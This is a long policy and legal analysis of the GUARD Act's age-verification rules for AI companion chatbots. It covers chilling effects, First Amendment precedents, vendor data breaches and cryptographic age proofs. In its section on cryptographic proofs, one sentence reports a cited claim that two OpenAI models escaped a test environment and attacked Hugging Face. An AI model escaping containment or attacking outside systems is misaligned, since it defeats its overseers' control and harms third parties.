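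Because participants were assigned at random, the type of check caused these differences, but it is less clear that loss of anonymity did. Their most common explanations were distrust of the company doing the checking and fear of what a thief could do with an uploaded ID. Some objected to having their ID "tied to what I watch online", which is Coleman's concern, but Cranor and colleagues list this among the less common reasons. Some participants may not have had an ID within reach.

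The email result also complicates Coleman's argument. *More Data on Online Age Authentication Balk Rates* (Goldman, 2026) reports that participants in the email group read that the service would analyze information about their employer and financial activities, including mortgages and credit cards. That could reveal far more about a person than a face scan, yet 86 percent went ahead. Goldman, a law professor who opposes age-check mandates, notes that the email method required no further effort and that its description was vague. People seem to have reacted more to what they had to hand over than to what the service could learn about them.

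This matters for the GUARD Act because a confirmation from a phone or app store would also take little effort. Lin and colleagues did not test that method but suggest it for future work. If it worked like the email check, most adults might accept it while barely noticing the loss of privacy.

The stakes in the experiment were also low. Participants who refused missed a few film clips, and Goldman cautions that joining an academic study is not a "mission-critical life task". He also stresses that refusal rates vary with the service, the method and the people. His earlier post, *How Often Do Consumers Balk at Doing Online Age Authentication?*, describes research in which 22 percent of people trying to buy alcohol online said they would do something other than complete the check. Someone attached to a companion chatbot after a year of conversations would probably put up with more than someone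 offered a film clip, while a frightened person who has never used one might put up with less. The experiment's sample could also push its refusal figures up, since 84 percent of participants came from Reddit, where people commonly post under pseudonyms.

People who refuse an ID check also do not necessarily give up the activity it restricts. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed individuals' browsing after 25 states passed age-verification laws for pornography and prominent sites responded by blocking everyone in those states. Of every 100 hours people had spent on the top adult sites, about 50 were on sites that ignored the laws and remained available. People kept up another 30 by using virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, moved 10 to sites that had not blocked them, and gave up the remaining 10.

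Searches showed a similar shift. The preprint *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* reported that three months after such laws passed, searches for the main site that complied had fallen by 51 percent and searches for a site that did not comply had risen by 48.1 percent. The study was published as *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026).

Neither study isolates the effect of an ID check, because a site that blocks a whole state never offers its visitors one. But both suggest that adults turned away from AI companions would look for substitutes. Some would use a general assistant, which the committee text lets them do without a check. Others would use a foreign app that ignored American law and might protect their private information less carefully. Far fewer people would therefore give up on asking their questions than would refuse the check.

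### Evidence on surveillance

Research on surveillance is closer to Coleman's concern because it studies people who worry that someone might be watching what they read. In June 2013, newspapers revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting huge amounts of internet communications. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. Views dropped by about 30 percent immediately after the revelations, or by just under 25 percent when Penney excluded the article on Hamas, whose readership had risen sharply during two conflicts in Gaza.

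Not all of this drop was due to fear, because views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15 percent that month. That leaves roughly 10 percentage points to attribute to the revelations. Penney also looked at articles on domestic security agencies, infrastructure and popular subjects such as television shows, and found no statistically significant drop in any group. He compares his result with Marthews and Tucker's finding that Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by 5 percent after the same news.

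Penney also reports a lasting decline, but the long-term trend did not change significantly when the Hamas article was included. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, part of his later book, he calls the evidence "clear and compelling". That seems too strong for a before-and-after comparison without a true control group, though the contrast with the other groups of articles makes the evidence hard to dismiss. Wikipedia's readers also had an unusual reason to worry, since they were looking up terrorism and an intelligence agency was watching. Users of companion chatbots would have to identify themselves more directly, but to a company, and their conversations would usually be about subjects of no interest to the police.

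An experiment avoids some of these problems. Odermatt, Kappeler and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Dynamics of Chilling Effects of Dataveillance*, found that people repeatedly made aware of data surveillance felt less comfortable searching for information, voicing opinions and disclosing things about themselves than a control group did. Their discomfort with disclosing grew over time. These results measure comfort, though, and people do many things online despite feeling uncomfortable.

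*LLMs for health* (2026) found that people who saw more risk in health chatbots were less inclined to use them and to disclose information to them. Perceived benefits had a much stronger association with both. For intention to use, the coefficient was 0.51 for benefits and −0.16 for risks. In a study of empathetic chatbots, most participants took no steps to protect their privacy.

That counts against the idea that most users would stop confiding in chatbots as soon as their anonymity was threatened. It does not show how they would respond if asked for a driver's license, because nobody had asked them for one. They may confide freely now because they feel anonymous enough. The evidence as a whole supports Coleman's claim that some people would not ask, especially if companies insisted on uploaded IDs. It does not reliably show how many, and the number could be small if most companies relied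 on phones and app stores instead.

### From pamphlets to private questions

Coleman (2026) set out the legal basis for his view in January, before the Senate committee took up the bill, in testimony to Kentucky legislators titled *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech*. He cited *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) for the right to speak anonymously and *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) for the right to receive lawful information and ideas. His argument about chatbots needs both rights.

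The Supreme Court began protecting anonymous speakers in *Talley v. California* (1960), when it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that required every handbill to carry the names and addresses of the people responsible for it. Manuel Talley had handed out leaflets calling for a boycott of merchants whose suppliers discriminated in hiring. The city argued that the rule helped it trace fraud and libel, but the ordinance was not limited to fraudulent or libelous handbills. In *McIntyre*, Ohio had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for distributing unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The Court ruled for her side and described anonymity as "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". It recognized that writers might fear retaliation from an employer or an official, or simply value their privacy.

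Coleman's harassed employee has the same fear of retaliation. But Talley and McIntyre were addressing the public, and the laws would have forced them to identify themselves to their readers, whereas a chatbot user has no readers. Publius is a weak precedent for the same reason, since Hamilton, Madison and Jay were hiding their names from the public and could hardly have hidden them from everyone who handled their manuscripts. Coleman uses the example to argue that if "even public debate" sometimes needs this protection, private questions need it too. That is a reasonable policy argument, but neither leaflet case decided whether private questions get the same protection.

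*Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002) supports the case for anonymous chatbot use. An Ohio village required people who went door to door for a cause to register with the mayor's office and carry a permit bearing their name. Jehovah's Witnesses challenged the rule, and the Supreme Court struck it down. The Court held that canvassers could still have an interest in keeping their names private even though they show their faces to the people they visit. By the same reasoning, a chatbot user who has given a company an email address has not given up all claim to anonymity. However, Stratton's canvassers had to register with the government, while the GUARD Act would have users identify themselves to a private company.

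Of the four cases critics could cite for a reader's privacy, *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) is the closest. A federal law told the Post Office to hold back foreign mail that officials classed as "communist political propaganda" and deliver it only if the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, a publisher, sued after the Post Office held back a copy of the *Peking Review*. He wanted to read lawful material without first telling the government. The Court struck down the law because having to ask for the mail was "almost certain to have a deterrent effect", particularly on people in sensitive jobs.

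The parallel with the Post Office is imperfect. The Post Office singled out mail for its political content, and the request went straight to a federal agency. Under the GUARD Act, adults would prove their age to use a type of product, regardless of the views it expressed, and the government would not be notified. But the bill's findings describe AI companions as products that manipulate and exploit, so a person might well hesitate to go on record as wanting one.

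In *Denver Area Educational Telecommunications Consortium v. FCC* (1996), the Court struck down a rule that made cable operators block certain sexual programs on leased channels until a subscriber asked for them in writing. The rule was meant to protect children, and the cable operator would have held the list of subscribers. The Court still worried that people would fear the operator might disclose the list and damage their reputations, and it cited *Lamont*. *Denver Area* therefore helps extend *Lamont*'s reasoning from the Post Office to private companies. Together, the two cases support Coleman better than Publius does.

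Neither case involved a machine that composes its answers. FIRE's *Same old playbook, new target* compares prompting a chatbot to asking a search engine a question, where the user chooses words to seek information. On that view, the user's right to ask and to read does not depend on whether the software has any rights. *Stanley* also helps, since the Court refused to let Georgia punish a man for the films he kept at home, but the case did not concern identification.

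Courts have also been wary of claims that rest on fear alone. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people objected to the Army's gathering of information about civilians, and the Court held that a "subjective" chill was no substitute for a specific harm. It used the same reasoning in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), when it dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance as too speculative. This should be a smaller obstacle for opponents of the GUARD Act, because a user whose account freezes on the day the law takes effect has suffered a concrete harm, as Lamont did when his mail failed to arrive.

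Coleman is right that the check burdens lawful speech for at least some adults, assuming that conversations with companion chatbots are protected. That burden may still be constitutional if the government has a good enough reason for it. The Supreme Court upheld an age check for pornography sites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025).

### Could the government find out who asked?

Some critics describe the bill as a surveillance measure. Reason Foundation claims that it "builds a national identity database of every chatbot user". EFF wrote in an older post about a social media bill, S. 1291, that all age-verification systems are "surveillance systems".

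Neither version of the GUARD Act creates a central database or tells companies to send records to the government, so the database claim is wrong. The records would be spread among companies, vendors, banks and phone makers. The committee text forbids a companion company and the vendor that checks ages for it to share, transfer or sell age-verification data to "any other entity", or to keep it longer than is reasonably necessary. The introduced text put these limits only on the chatbot company. The committee text also bars companies from hiring vendors based in or closely affiliated with a "covered nation", which in federal defense law means China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

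The GUARD Act does not address demands for data from American officials. Read literally, its ban on sharing age-verification data with "any other entity" might include the police. A court would probably not read it that way, because Congress usually uses explicit language when it wants to shield records from subpoenas. The federal census statute, for instance, makes the copies of census reports that businesses keep "immune from legal process". The GUARD Act contains nothing similar. The ban also does not protect the conversations themselves, because it covers only age-verification data.

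Police can already subpoena chatbot companies for user data, and the companies must comply with valid demands, according to the study of women's reproductive-health questions. The study found no evidence that popular chatbots such as ChatGPT carry out proactive surveillance. Suppose a state prosecutor wants to know who asked a companion chatbot about abortion pills. At present the company might have only a throwaway email address, and the prosecutor would have to go to the email provider, and then perhaps an internet provider, to find a name. If the company had kept a copy of the user's driver's license, one demand could be enough to identify the user. If it had received only a confirmation of adulthood from a phone maker, the prosecutor would be little better off than now.

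Much depends on what data companies keep. The committee text lets them retain data for as long as is reasonably necessary to verify a user's age "or maintain compliance with this Act". A company facing heavy penalties would want proof that it had checked its users. It could keep only a record that a check took place, but a cautious lawyer might prefer to keep the evidence used in the check, and the text does not clearly forbid that.

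The committee struck a provision that had strengthened critics' argument. It expressly allowed the Attorney General to subpoena companies for documents or testimony when investigating violations of the age-check rules or the companion ban. The Attorney General could still sue a company and demand relevant records before trial, and prosecutors would keep their existing powers in criminal investigations. The change makes it harder to search a company's age-check records before filing a case, but it does not stop a demand for one user's identity in an unrelated investigation.

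Congress could close much of this gap while keeping age checks. It could require companies to delete identity documents as soon as a check is done, let them prove compliance with a record that contains no name, and make any remaining age-verification data immune from legal process, as it did for the census.

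## The risks of collecting identity data

Before the committee vote, Amy Bos of NetChoice warned in a statement carried by Roll Call that the bill would make AI companies "collect and store highly sensitive personal data into honeypots", meaning stores of data valuable enough to attract thieves. The Disruptive Competition Project's *The Hidden Costs and Data Vulnerabilities of the GUARD Act* also predicts "gold mines for hackers". Both were criticizing the bill as introduced. The committee's version would let a company comply without seeing an ID, so the size of the risk depends on which kind of check the company chooses and what data it keeps.

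### How the checks work

The most demanding check begins with a photograph of a driver's license or passport. Software reads the birth date and looks for signs of forgery. The user then takes a selfie, often while blinking or turning their head to show that they are really there, and the software compares it with the photo on the document. The selfie makes it harder to use somebody else's license. Whoever runs the check then has, at least briefly, the user's name, address, birth date, license number and two pictures of their face.

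A bank check relies on the identity check the bank did when it opened the account. The user logs in to the bank and gives it permission to tell the company whether they are an adult. Some services instead make a small charge to a credit card, assuming that cardholders are adults. This is weaker evidence, because a teenager can carry a card on a parent's account. The committee text refers to "age information" that comes from an ID the customer gave the bank, so a working card number might not be enough.

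With a device or app-store signal, the phone maker or store checks the user's ID once and records that the account belongs to an adult. Apps can then look up the account's adult status. A birth date typed in during phone setup would not count, so a phone maker that holds only typed dates would first have to ask its customers for documents.

ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) proposes a device signal that parents would use to mark a child's phone. Apps with age-restricted content would block users on marked phones and ask other users for no information. This would collect far less data than ID checks, but it would not satisfy the GUARD Act, which requires evidence that each user is an adult.

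In facial age estimation, the user looks into a camera, and software trained on faces of known age estimates their age. Because the estimate can be wrong, a service may accept people who look 25 or older and ask everyone else for further proof. The software can run on the user's phone, which then sends only the result, or on a vendor's server, which receives the picture.

Some age estimates rely on account data instead of a face. ChatGPT predicts age from signals such as how long an account has existed and what times of day its owner is active, according to ITIF. Adults it mistakes for minors can correct the error with a selfie.

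With a cryptographic proof, the website never receives the user's ID. An issuer, such as a state licensing office, checks the ID and saves a digitally signed record of the user's birth date on their phone. When a companion app asks for proof of age, it sends the phone a new random number. The phone uses this number to calculate a *zero-knowledge proof*, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. Here, the statement is roughly "this phone holds a record with the issuer's valid signature, and the birth date in that record is at least 18 years ago".

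The app checks the calculation using the issuer's public key, a number that anyone may know. It cannot recover the name, birth date or signature from the calculation. The random number stops people from copying and reusing an old proof. In a well-designed system, the issuer takes no part in this check, so it does not learn which app requested the proof.

| Check | Who handles the ID or face | What the companion company needs to receive | Committee text |
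|---|---|---|---|
| ID and selfie | The company or its vendor | "Adult", if a vendor does the check | Names ID; does not require a selfie |
| Bank record | The bank, when it opened the account | "Adult" | Named |
| Device or app-store signal | The phone maker or store, once | "Adult" | Named |
| Facial age estimation | The user's phone or a vendor | "Adult" or an estimated age | Perhaps, under the catch-all clause |
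| Cryptographic proof | The issuer, once | The proof itself | Not named, but probably acceptable |

A cryptographic proof should qualify under the catch-all clause even on a narrow reading, because it starts from an ID, as the listed methods do.

### Whether age estimation would qualify

It is less clear how the GUARD Act treats age estimation. Even the introduced text did not mention it, so R Street's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice*, an article from a free-market think tank, is wrong to claim that the bill specifically bars developers from "merely estimating user age".

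The introduced text, however, required every user to go through every method. This would have ruled out the most practical way to use estimation, which is to scan most people's faces and ask for an ID only when the result is doubtful. The committee text has no such rule, and it accepts a method that works "alone or in conjunction with" others, which fits a face scan backed up by an ID check.

The committee text asks only for "reasonable certainty" about a user's age, so it allows for some error. Opponents of age estimation could still argue that the listed methods all start from an ID, and that a company must "determine" whether someone is an adult, which sounds firmer than guessing. But a company that set a high cutoff age and offered a second check would have a good case, unlike one that accepted everyone who looked 18.

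### How accurate face scans are

NIST, the US government's standards institute, tests age-estimation software. In 2014, the best program it tested came within five years of a person's true age 67 percent of the time, and its average error was 4.3 years. That error is too large to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, so services use a higher cutoff.

One of NIST's current tests, Challenge 25, imitates a shop that asks anyone who looks under 25 for ID. *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, explains that the test measures how reliably software flags people close to 17 for a further check. A false positive is a minor whom the software lets through as old enough. In NIST's first round in 2024, false positive rates ran from 4.7 to 35.3 percent, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates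 with high marks from NIST*. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the best program's rate in a later update was 1.7 percent, plus or minus one percentage point.

That program would therefore wrongly pass about 17 of every 1,000 minors in the test. Discussing the 2024 results, Patrick Grother, who runs biometric testing at NIST, had already said that age estimation was potentially as effective as checking the birth date on an ID. This suggests that age estimation can be accurate enough without documents, at least for companies that buy the best software and use a cutoff of 25.

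A cutoff of 25 keeps most 17-year-olds out, but it also stops many people aged 18 to 24, and the false positive rate doesn't show how many. ITIF cites a rate of 99.3 percent from Yoti, a large vendor, but that figure is for 13- to 17-year-olds and doesn't show how many adults are stopped either. ITIF also notes that accuracy varies with image quality, gender and region of birth, though Biometric Update reports that demographic differences are smaller in newer programs.

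Suppose a companion app has one million adult users and its face scan wrongly refuses 5 percent of them. Those 50,000 adults would need another way to prove their age. The bill also requires repeat checks. If the app scanned everyone once a year and each year's errors were independent, it would wrongly refuse about 143,000 people (1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 percent) at least once in three years. The real total would probably be lower, since software tends to misjudge the same young-looking faces every time.

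Most of these people could show an ID instead. But they would then lose the privacy that a face scan was supposed to give them, and the app or its vendor would have 50,000 documents to protect after the first round alone.

### Adults without an ID or a bank account

EFF says "millions" of Americans lack current government ID or an account at a major bank. It gives no specific figure, but surveys support the claim. The University of Maryland's *Who Lacks ID in America Today?* (2024) found that nearly 21 million voting-age citizens had no current driver's license. About 2.6 million, or just over 1 percent, had no government photo ID of any kind. Those figures exclude noncitizens. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's 2023 household survey found that 4.2 percent of American households, about 5.6 million, had no bank or credit union account.

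The smaller ID figure is more relevant to the GUARD Act, because people without a driver's license may have a passport or a state ID card. The committee text also requires only an ID that "can determine the adult status" of its owner, and an expired license still shows a birth date. The text also accepts "another form of identification corroborated by authentic documentation", which might cover a student card backed by a birth certificate. But vendors may be stricter than the bill, and software that checks for forgeries may well reject an expired document or a type of document it wasn't built to check.

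The alternatives help people without ID less than the length of the list suggests. Banks generally want an ID before they open an account, and the phone and app-store signals also have to come from an ID, so someone who has never had one will tend to fail all the named checks. A face scan would get most 60-year-olds through but would be much less useful to a 19-year-old who has no license and looks 17, and the bill doesn't require any company to offer face scans.

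### What thieves have already taken

The critics' warnings about theft have precedent. In October 2025, Discord, a chat platform, disclosed that someone had broken into a customer-service vendor's system. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) said that ID photos of about 70,000 users may have leaked. The vendor had the photos because it used them to review "age-related appeals", the fallback stage that an adult would reach after a face scan went wrong.

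The hackers claimed to have more than two million ID photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Discord disputed the hackers' figures and said they were trying to extort money. The vendor, 5CA, denied that anyone had compromised its systems, according to BeyondMachines' *Discord reports breach at third-party customer service provider exposing user information* (2025). The two companies' disagreement about where the theft happened makes it harder for users to decide whom to trust with a passport.

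In February 2026 Discord faced criticism again, this time over Persona, a vendor that also checks ages for OpenAI. Gioino (2026) reported in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* that researchers had found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files on the open internet. The files, which were code for the pages users see, indicated that Persona's software could run 269 checks, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for news that linked a person to terrorism or espionage. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that the code was already on every user's device and that clients choose which checks they need.

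This incident was much less serious than the theft of IDs, but it showed how hard it is for users to learn what happens to their documents. Discord said vendors deleted IDs "in most cases, immediately after age confirmation", but according to an archived version of its own help page, Persona could store submissions for up to seven days. Song told Fortune that Persona deleted the data immediately.

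The largest case by far came to light on September 1, when Krebs (2026) reported in *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses* that a criminal service called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million driver's licenses from the United States and Canada. Krebs's own license was among them, in six images that included infrared and ultraviolet scans, which show hidden security features and could help a forger. Krebs compared the dates on the scans with people's travel records and traced the scans to IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks IDs for car-rental firms, marijuana dispensaries and other businesses.

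IDScan confirmed a breach but gave a much lower figure, estimating in a notice to the Illinois attorney general that 13 to 15 million people were affected (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). The company did not explain how it arrived at this preliminary estimate. One person can appear in the files several times, since each visit to a rental counter may produce a new scan, but duplicates would explain the whole difference only if people averaged at least ten scans each.

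These scans came mostly from shop counters, so the breach is not direct evidence about online age checks. But Techdirt's *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026) pointed out that IDScan sells those too. Its conclusion that "There is no safe age verification" goes further than the evidence, because a company that accepts a phone's "adult" signal instead of a license has no license for hackers to steal.

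The breach shows how much data a vendor may keep without needing it. *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (Krebs, 2026) found that new IDScan customers' accounts stored every record by default, and that customers on the cheapest plan had to move to a more expensive one to get the option to delete scans. Craig Allen Keefner, an analyst who tracks the industry, told Krebs that such systems treat a scan as "a record to be archived", when the business needs only a yes or a no. Keefner's group looked at 26 vendors in September and found that ten published nothing about how long they kept ID images.

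### The bill's data rules

The committee text has rules on most of these points. It limits what companion companies and their vendors may collect, keep and share, and requires them to maintain "reasonable data security", protect age-check data against unauthorized access and use industry-standard encryption whenever they transmit it.

Under these rules, a vendor that kept every license indefinitely would break the law unless it could show that compliance required it. Running watchlist searches on people who only wanted to prove they were over 18 would also be hard to justify. The bill makes a companion company responsible for its vendor's work, so the company could not shift the blame for a breach onto the vendor, as Discord tried to do.

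The rules still leave much to judgment. The bill explicitly requires encryption only for data in transit, but the IDScan thieves took files from cloud storage. A court might well decide that "reasonable" security includes encrypting stored IDs, but the bill does not explicitly require it. The bill also sets no deadline for deletion. By contrast, an Arizona law on adult websites, which Keefner cites, forbids keeping any of the material used in a check.

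The bill gives users no right to sue a company that breaks these rules, so they would have to rely on the Attorney General, state officials seeking court orders, or other laws. People sued IDScan within days, Smalley (2026) reported in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans for sale*, but a lawsuit cannot restore the secrecy of stolen data such as birth dates.

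A strict deletion rule would not stop hackers who are already inside a system from copying documents as they arrive. IDScan's customers make more than 22 million scans a month, and the company told Illinois that the hackers had access for about five months. If they had copied every new scan in that time, they could have collected about 110 million, even if IDScan had deleted each one the next day. Deletion protects people whose IDs were checked before a break-in, but collecting less data also reduces the risk to people checked during it.

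Read literally, the sharing ban might stop a companion company from sending a user's license to its own vendor, or stop the vendor from reporting the result. The bill lets companies hire vendors for ID checks, so a court would presumably allow both. Still, a phone maker might want clearer wording before it risked telling companion apps that a user is an adult.

Senators Britt and Blackburn, both cosponsors of the GUARD Act, signed a letter in November to IDScan, Persona and three other ID-checking companies. It urged them to reduce risk through "limited retention, collection, and sharing" of personal data "where possible", according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues press ID verification companies on data privacy practices* (2026). The committee text would make much of that request a legal duty in checks for AI companions, but it would also send those companies more business.

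### Whether this amounts to a national identity database

The bill creates no central database, contrary to Reason Foundation's claim, and its sharing ban would prohibit companies from pooling their age-check records into one. The think tank's briefing makes a better argument when it warns against keeping sensitive data in few places and says that the bill's limits on collection and retention do not "eliminate the underlying risk". Data can become concentrated without government action. IDScan served roughly 4,000 businesses, and a single break-in exposed customers of many of them. If most companion companies hired the same few vendors, those vendors could hold the IDs of a large share of companion users.

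Phone makers could end up with even more identity data. Apple and Google supply the operating systems of nearly all American smartphones, so if device signals became the usual way to prove adulthood, the two companies might see the IDs of most adults with a phone. They would need to record only that a user is an adult, and wouldn't need to keep the ID. But the bill's data rules might not bind them. The rules apply to a third party "used by" a companion company to check ages, and a phone maker could argue that it doesn't work for any of these companies because it offers the same signal to every app.

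If Congress relied on device signals, small companion apps, which may have little money for security, would not handle IDs, but a few very large companies would become the gatekeepers. Those companies can probably protect data better than a start-up can, but a failure at one of them would be much worse.

### Whether cryptographic proofs solve the problem

Supporters of age checks can reply that newer technology avoids the honeypot problem. If a phone can prove that its owner is over 18 and reveal nothing else, an AI companion company has no IDs that could be leaked. The European Commission has promoted an app that works this way, giving platforms only a cryptographic proof of age.

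Kolas (2026), in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, objects that Europeans still have to set up the app with a government ID or a similar credential, so there can still be a "goldmine for hackers" earlier in the process. Kolas adds that AI is making attacks more dangerous, and cites an incident in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. That incident did not involve identity records, but it is a reason to expect more capable attackers than the ones who stole data from IDScan.

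The strength of Kolas's objection depends on who issues the credential. A state licensing office already has its drivers' names, birth dates and photographs, so putting a signed proof of age on their phones adds little for a thief to steal. A private app that collects passports to issue the same proof creates a new target, at least until it deletes them. In both cases the companion company holds no identity documents to steal, which is a real improvement on having every app or its vendor ask for a license.

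Cryptographic proofs also can't help people who have no ID, and only some states offer digital licenses. The bigger problem is that the GUARD Act doesn't require anyone to use these proofs, so a user with one on their phone couldn't insist that a companion app accept it. A small app might pick the cheapest vendor. IDScan's cheapest plan kept everything, although the bill's retention limit would give the app a reason to pay for a better one.

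## Whether talking with a chatbot is protected speech

The First Amendment limits an age check on AI companions only if the check burdens something the amendment protects. That could be what the user writes to the chatbot, what the user reads in reply, or the company's decisions about how the chatbot should answer. Any of these could be protected without the chatbot itself having rights. An adult who objects to the ID check can argue that it burdens their own writing and reading. A company that objects to the bill's criminal offenses and mandatory notices would argue mostly that they burden its decisions about the chatbot's answers.

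### The user's own words

Someone who types "my boss humiliated me today" is expressing themselves, whatever the software does with it. Users can also express themselves through the answers they ask for. In a Florida case, EFF and another digital-rights group, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), filed a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) that gives the example of a polite email asking a neighbor to turn down the music. Even if a chatbot drafts the email, the message is still mainly the user's.

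This argument works well for role-play apps, where the user writes much of the story and may have invented the character. It works less well when users don't know what their prompts will produce. CDT and EFF describe a journalist whose prompts led Microsoft's chatbot to say it had secret, destructive desires, and they count its replies as his expression. But the replies astonished him, so it is hard to see how they were his message.

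A government can burden speech by burdening its tools, so the age check could burden an adult's speech even though someone who refuses it can write the same words in a diary, or to a general assistant that needs no check. In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although the newspapers could still print whatever they liked. Minnesota had singled out the press for special treatment, much as the GUARD Act singles out one kind of chatbot, though for a very different reason.

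### The right to read the answers

*Lamont* and *Stanley* establish that people have a right to receive lawful information. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the technology think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) bases the case for protecting chatbot output mainly on this right. He also cites *Martin v. City of Struthers* (1943), in which the Court sided with a Jehovah's Witness who had gone door to door with leaflets, ruling that the city could not decide for householders which leaflets they might receive. In Barthold's view, a text matters because of its effect on its reader, regardless of whether a person or a machine composed it.

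*Lamont* partly supports his argument. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so the Chinese publisher of the *Peking Review* would have had none. Corliss Lamont still had a right to read the magazine, so a reader's right doesn't depend on the source having rights of its own.

But people wrote the *Peking Review*, and none of the Supreme Court cases Barthold cites involved text that nobody had written. In one of them, *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), the Court protected consumers' right to receive advertisements for drug prices but remarked that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker". Opponents could use that remark against him. Barthold acknowledges that the Court has sometimes treated the right to hear as the counterpart of somebody's right to speak, but he cites other passages in which it valued the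 public's access to information for its own sake. A court could follow either line of cases.

### The company's decisions

Companies shape how a chatbot talks by choosing the text it learns from, writing rules for what it should and should not discuss, and paying people to rate its draft answers. CDT and EFF compare this to how Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the early chatbot ELIZA. His rules made it respond to "my mother" by asking about other family members, but to "my father" by asking more about the father. Weizenbaum could not foresee every reply, because the replies depended on what users typed, but the rules expressed his own ideas about conversation.

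The legal support comes from cases about selecting other people's speech. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Supreme Court held that parade organizers could choose who marched. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority said that social media companies engage in expression when they decide which posts to show, though the Court sent the cases back without deciding whether the state laws were valid. Coleman applies the same idea to chatbots in the essay RealClearWire distributed. He notes that Grok is modeled on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* while Claude follows a written "constitution", and fears federal rules would make chatbots more alike.

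Barthold's more vivid example is Google's image generator, which briefly produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in 2024. The public blamed Google, which soon changed how the generator worked. This is good evidence that companies control the general character of what their models produce, but weaker evidence that they control any single sentence, which nobody at the company may ever see. The distinction matters for the GUARD Act because the committee's definition of a companion depends on general character, such as whether a chatbot seems affectionate or keeps up a persona. Those are the features a company is most likely to have chosen deliberately.

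### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on the question came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death against Google and Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output and their users' right to receive it. Garcia replied that the amendment protects speech, not "predictive text outputs", according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). She also argued that even if the output were speech, it was too harmful for the amendment to protect.

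On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway, a federal district judge in Orlando, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She agreed with the companies that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive information, much as a beer seller in an earlier case could assert the rights of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying the beer it sold. But that right would help the company only if the chatbot's output was speech, and "at this stage" Conway was "not prepared to hold" that it was.

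Conway gave two reasons. The companies had compared Character.AI to video games and social media, both of which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how it resembled them. She wrote that they "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the software behind most chatbots). She also relied on a concurring opinion in *Moody*, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett imagined a platform that told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and left it to judge which posts those were. Barrett asked whether any human being would then have made an expressive choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked similar.

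The judge did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected, and she left the companies free to raise the argument again once there was evidence. Her ruling, as a district court decision, does not bind other courts. She also did not consider whether users' own prompts are speech, which is the part of an adult's case against the GUARD Act that depends least on whether the output is protected.

Free-speech lawyers attacked the order anyway. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls it plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech, though he would have accepted a question about who was speaking. He also blames the defense, which by his account stressed the listeners' rights and avoided claiming the output as the companies' own. This left the companies free to deny being publishers in a defamation suit, but it gave up some of their best First Amendment arguments.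 FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) describes Conway's reliance on Barrett's concurrence as "misplaced", and Goldman notes that a concurrence isn't the law.

Barthold argues that requiring a human choice behind each output would be unworkable. Jackson Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land, and no librarian knows every opinion on the shelves. These comparisons are imperfect, since Pollock could look at a finished canvas before showing it, and people wrote the library's books.

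Barthold's argument from consequences is more persuasive. If chatbot output is not speech, Congress could require every chatbot to give the government's preferred answer about an election, and neither the company nor its users could object under the First Amendment. Courts are unlikely to accept that result, and they could avoid it by treating output as speech and asking whether a particular law has a good enough justification.

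The conservatives John Ehrett and Brad Littlejohn argue in a *National Affairs* essay, which Barthold disputes, that free speech is a natural right of human beings, so AI companies should not have it. Even if they are right about companies, their argument doesn't defeat an adult user's claim, because the user is human.

In the same order, Conway allowed product-liability claims based on defects in the Character.AI app, but not on the "ideas or expressions" within it. The alleged defects included the app's failure to confirm users' ages. Supporters of the GUARD Act could therefore describe an age check as a safety feature, like a childproof cap.

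Barthold replies that a book is also a product, and that nobody calls it defective because its message is upsetting. Goldman thinks there is no real line between an app's design and its expression. He adds that an app can't be defective for lacking an age check, because the First Amendment "categorically" forbids the government from requiring one online. He wrote that before the *Paxton* decision on pornography sites, and his claim about the First Amendment is no longer true as a general rule.

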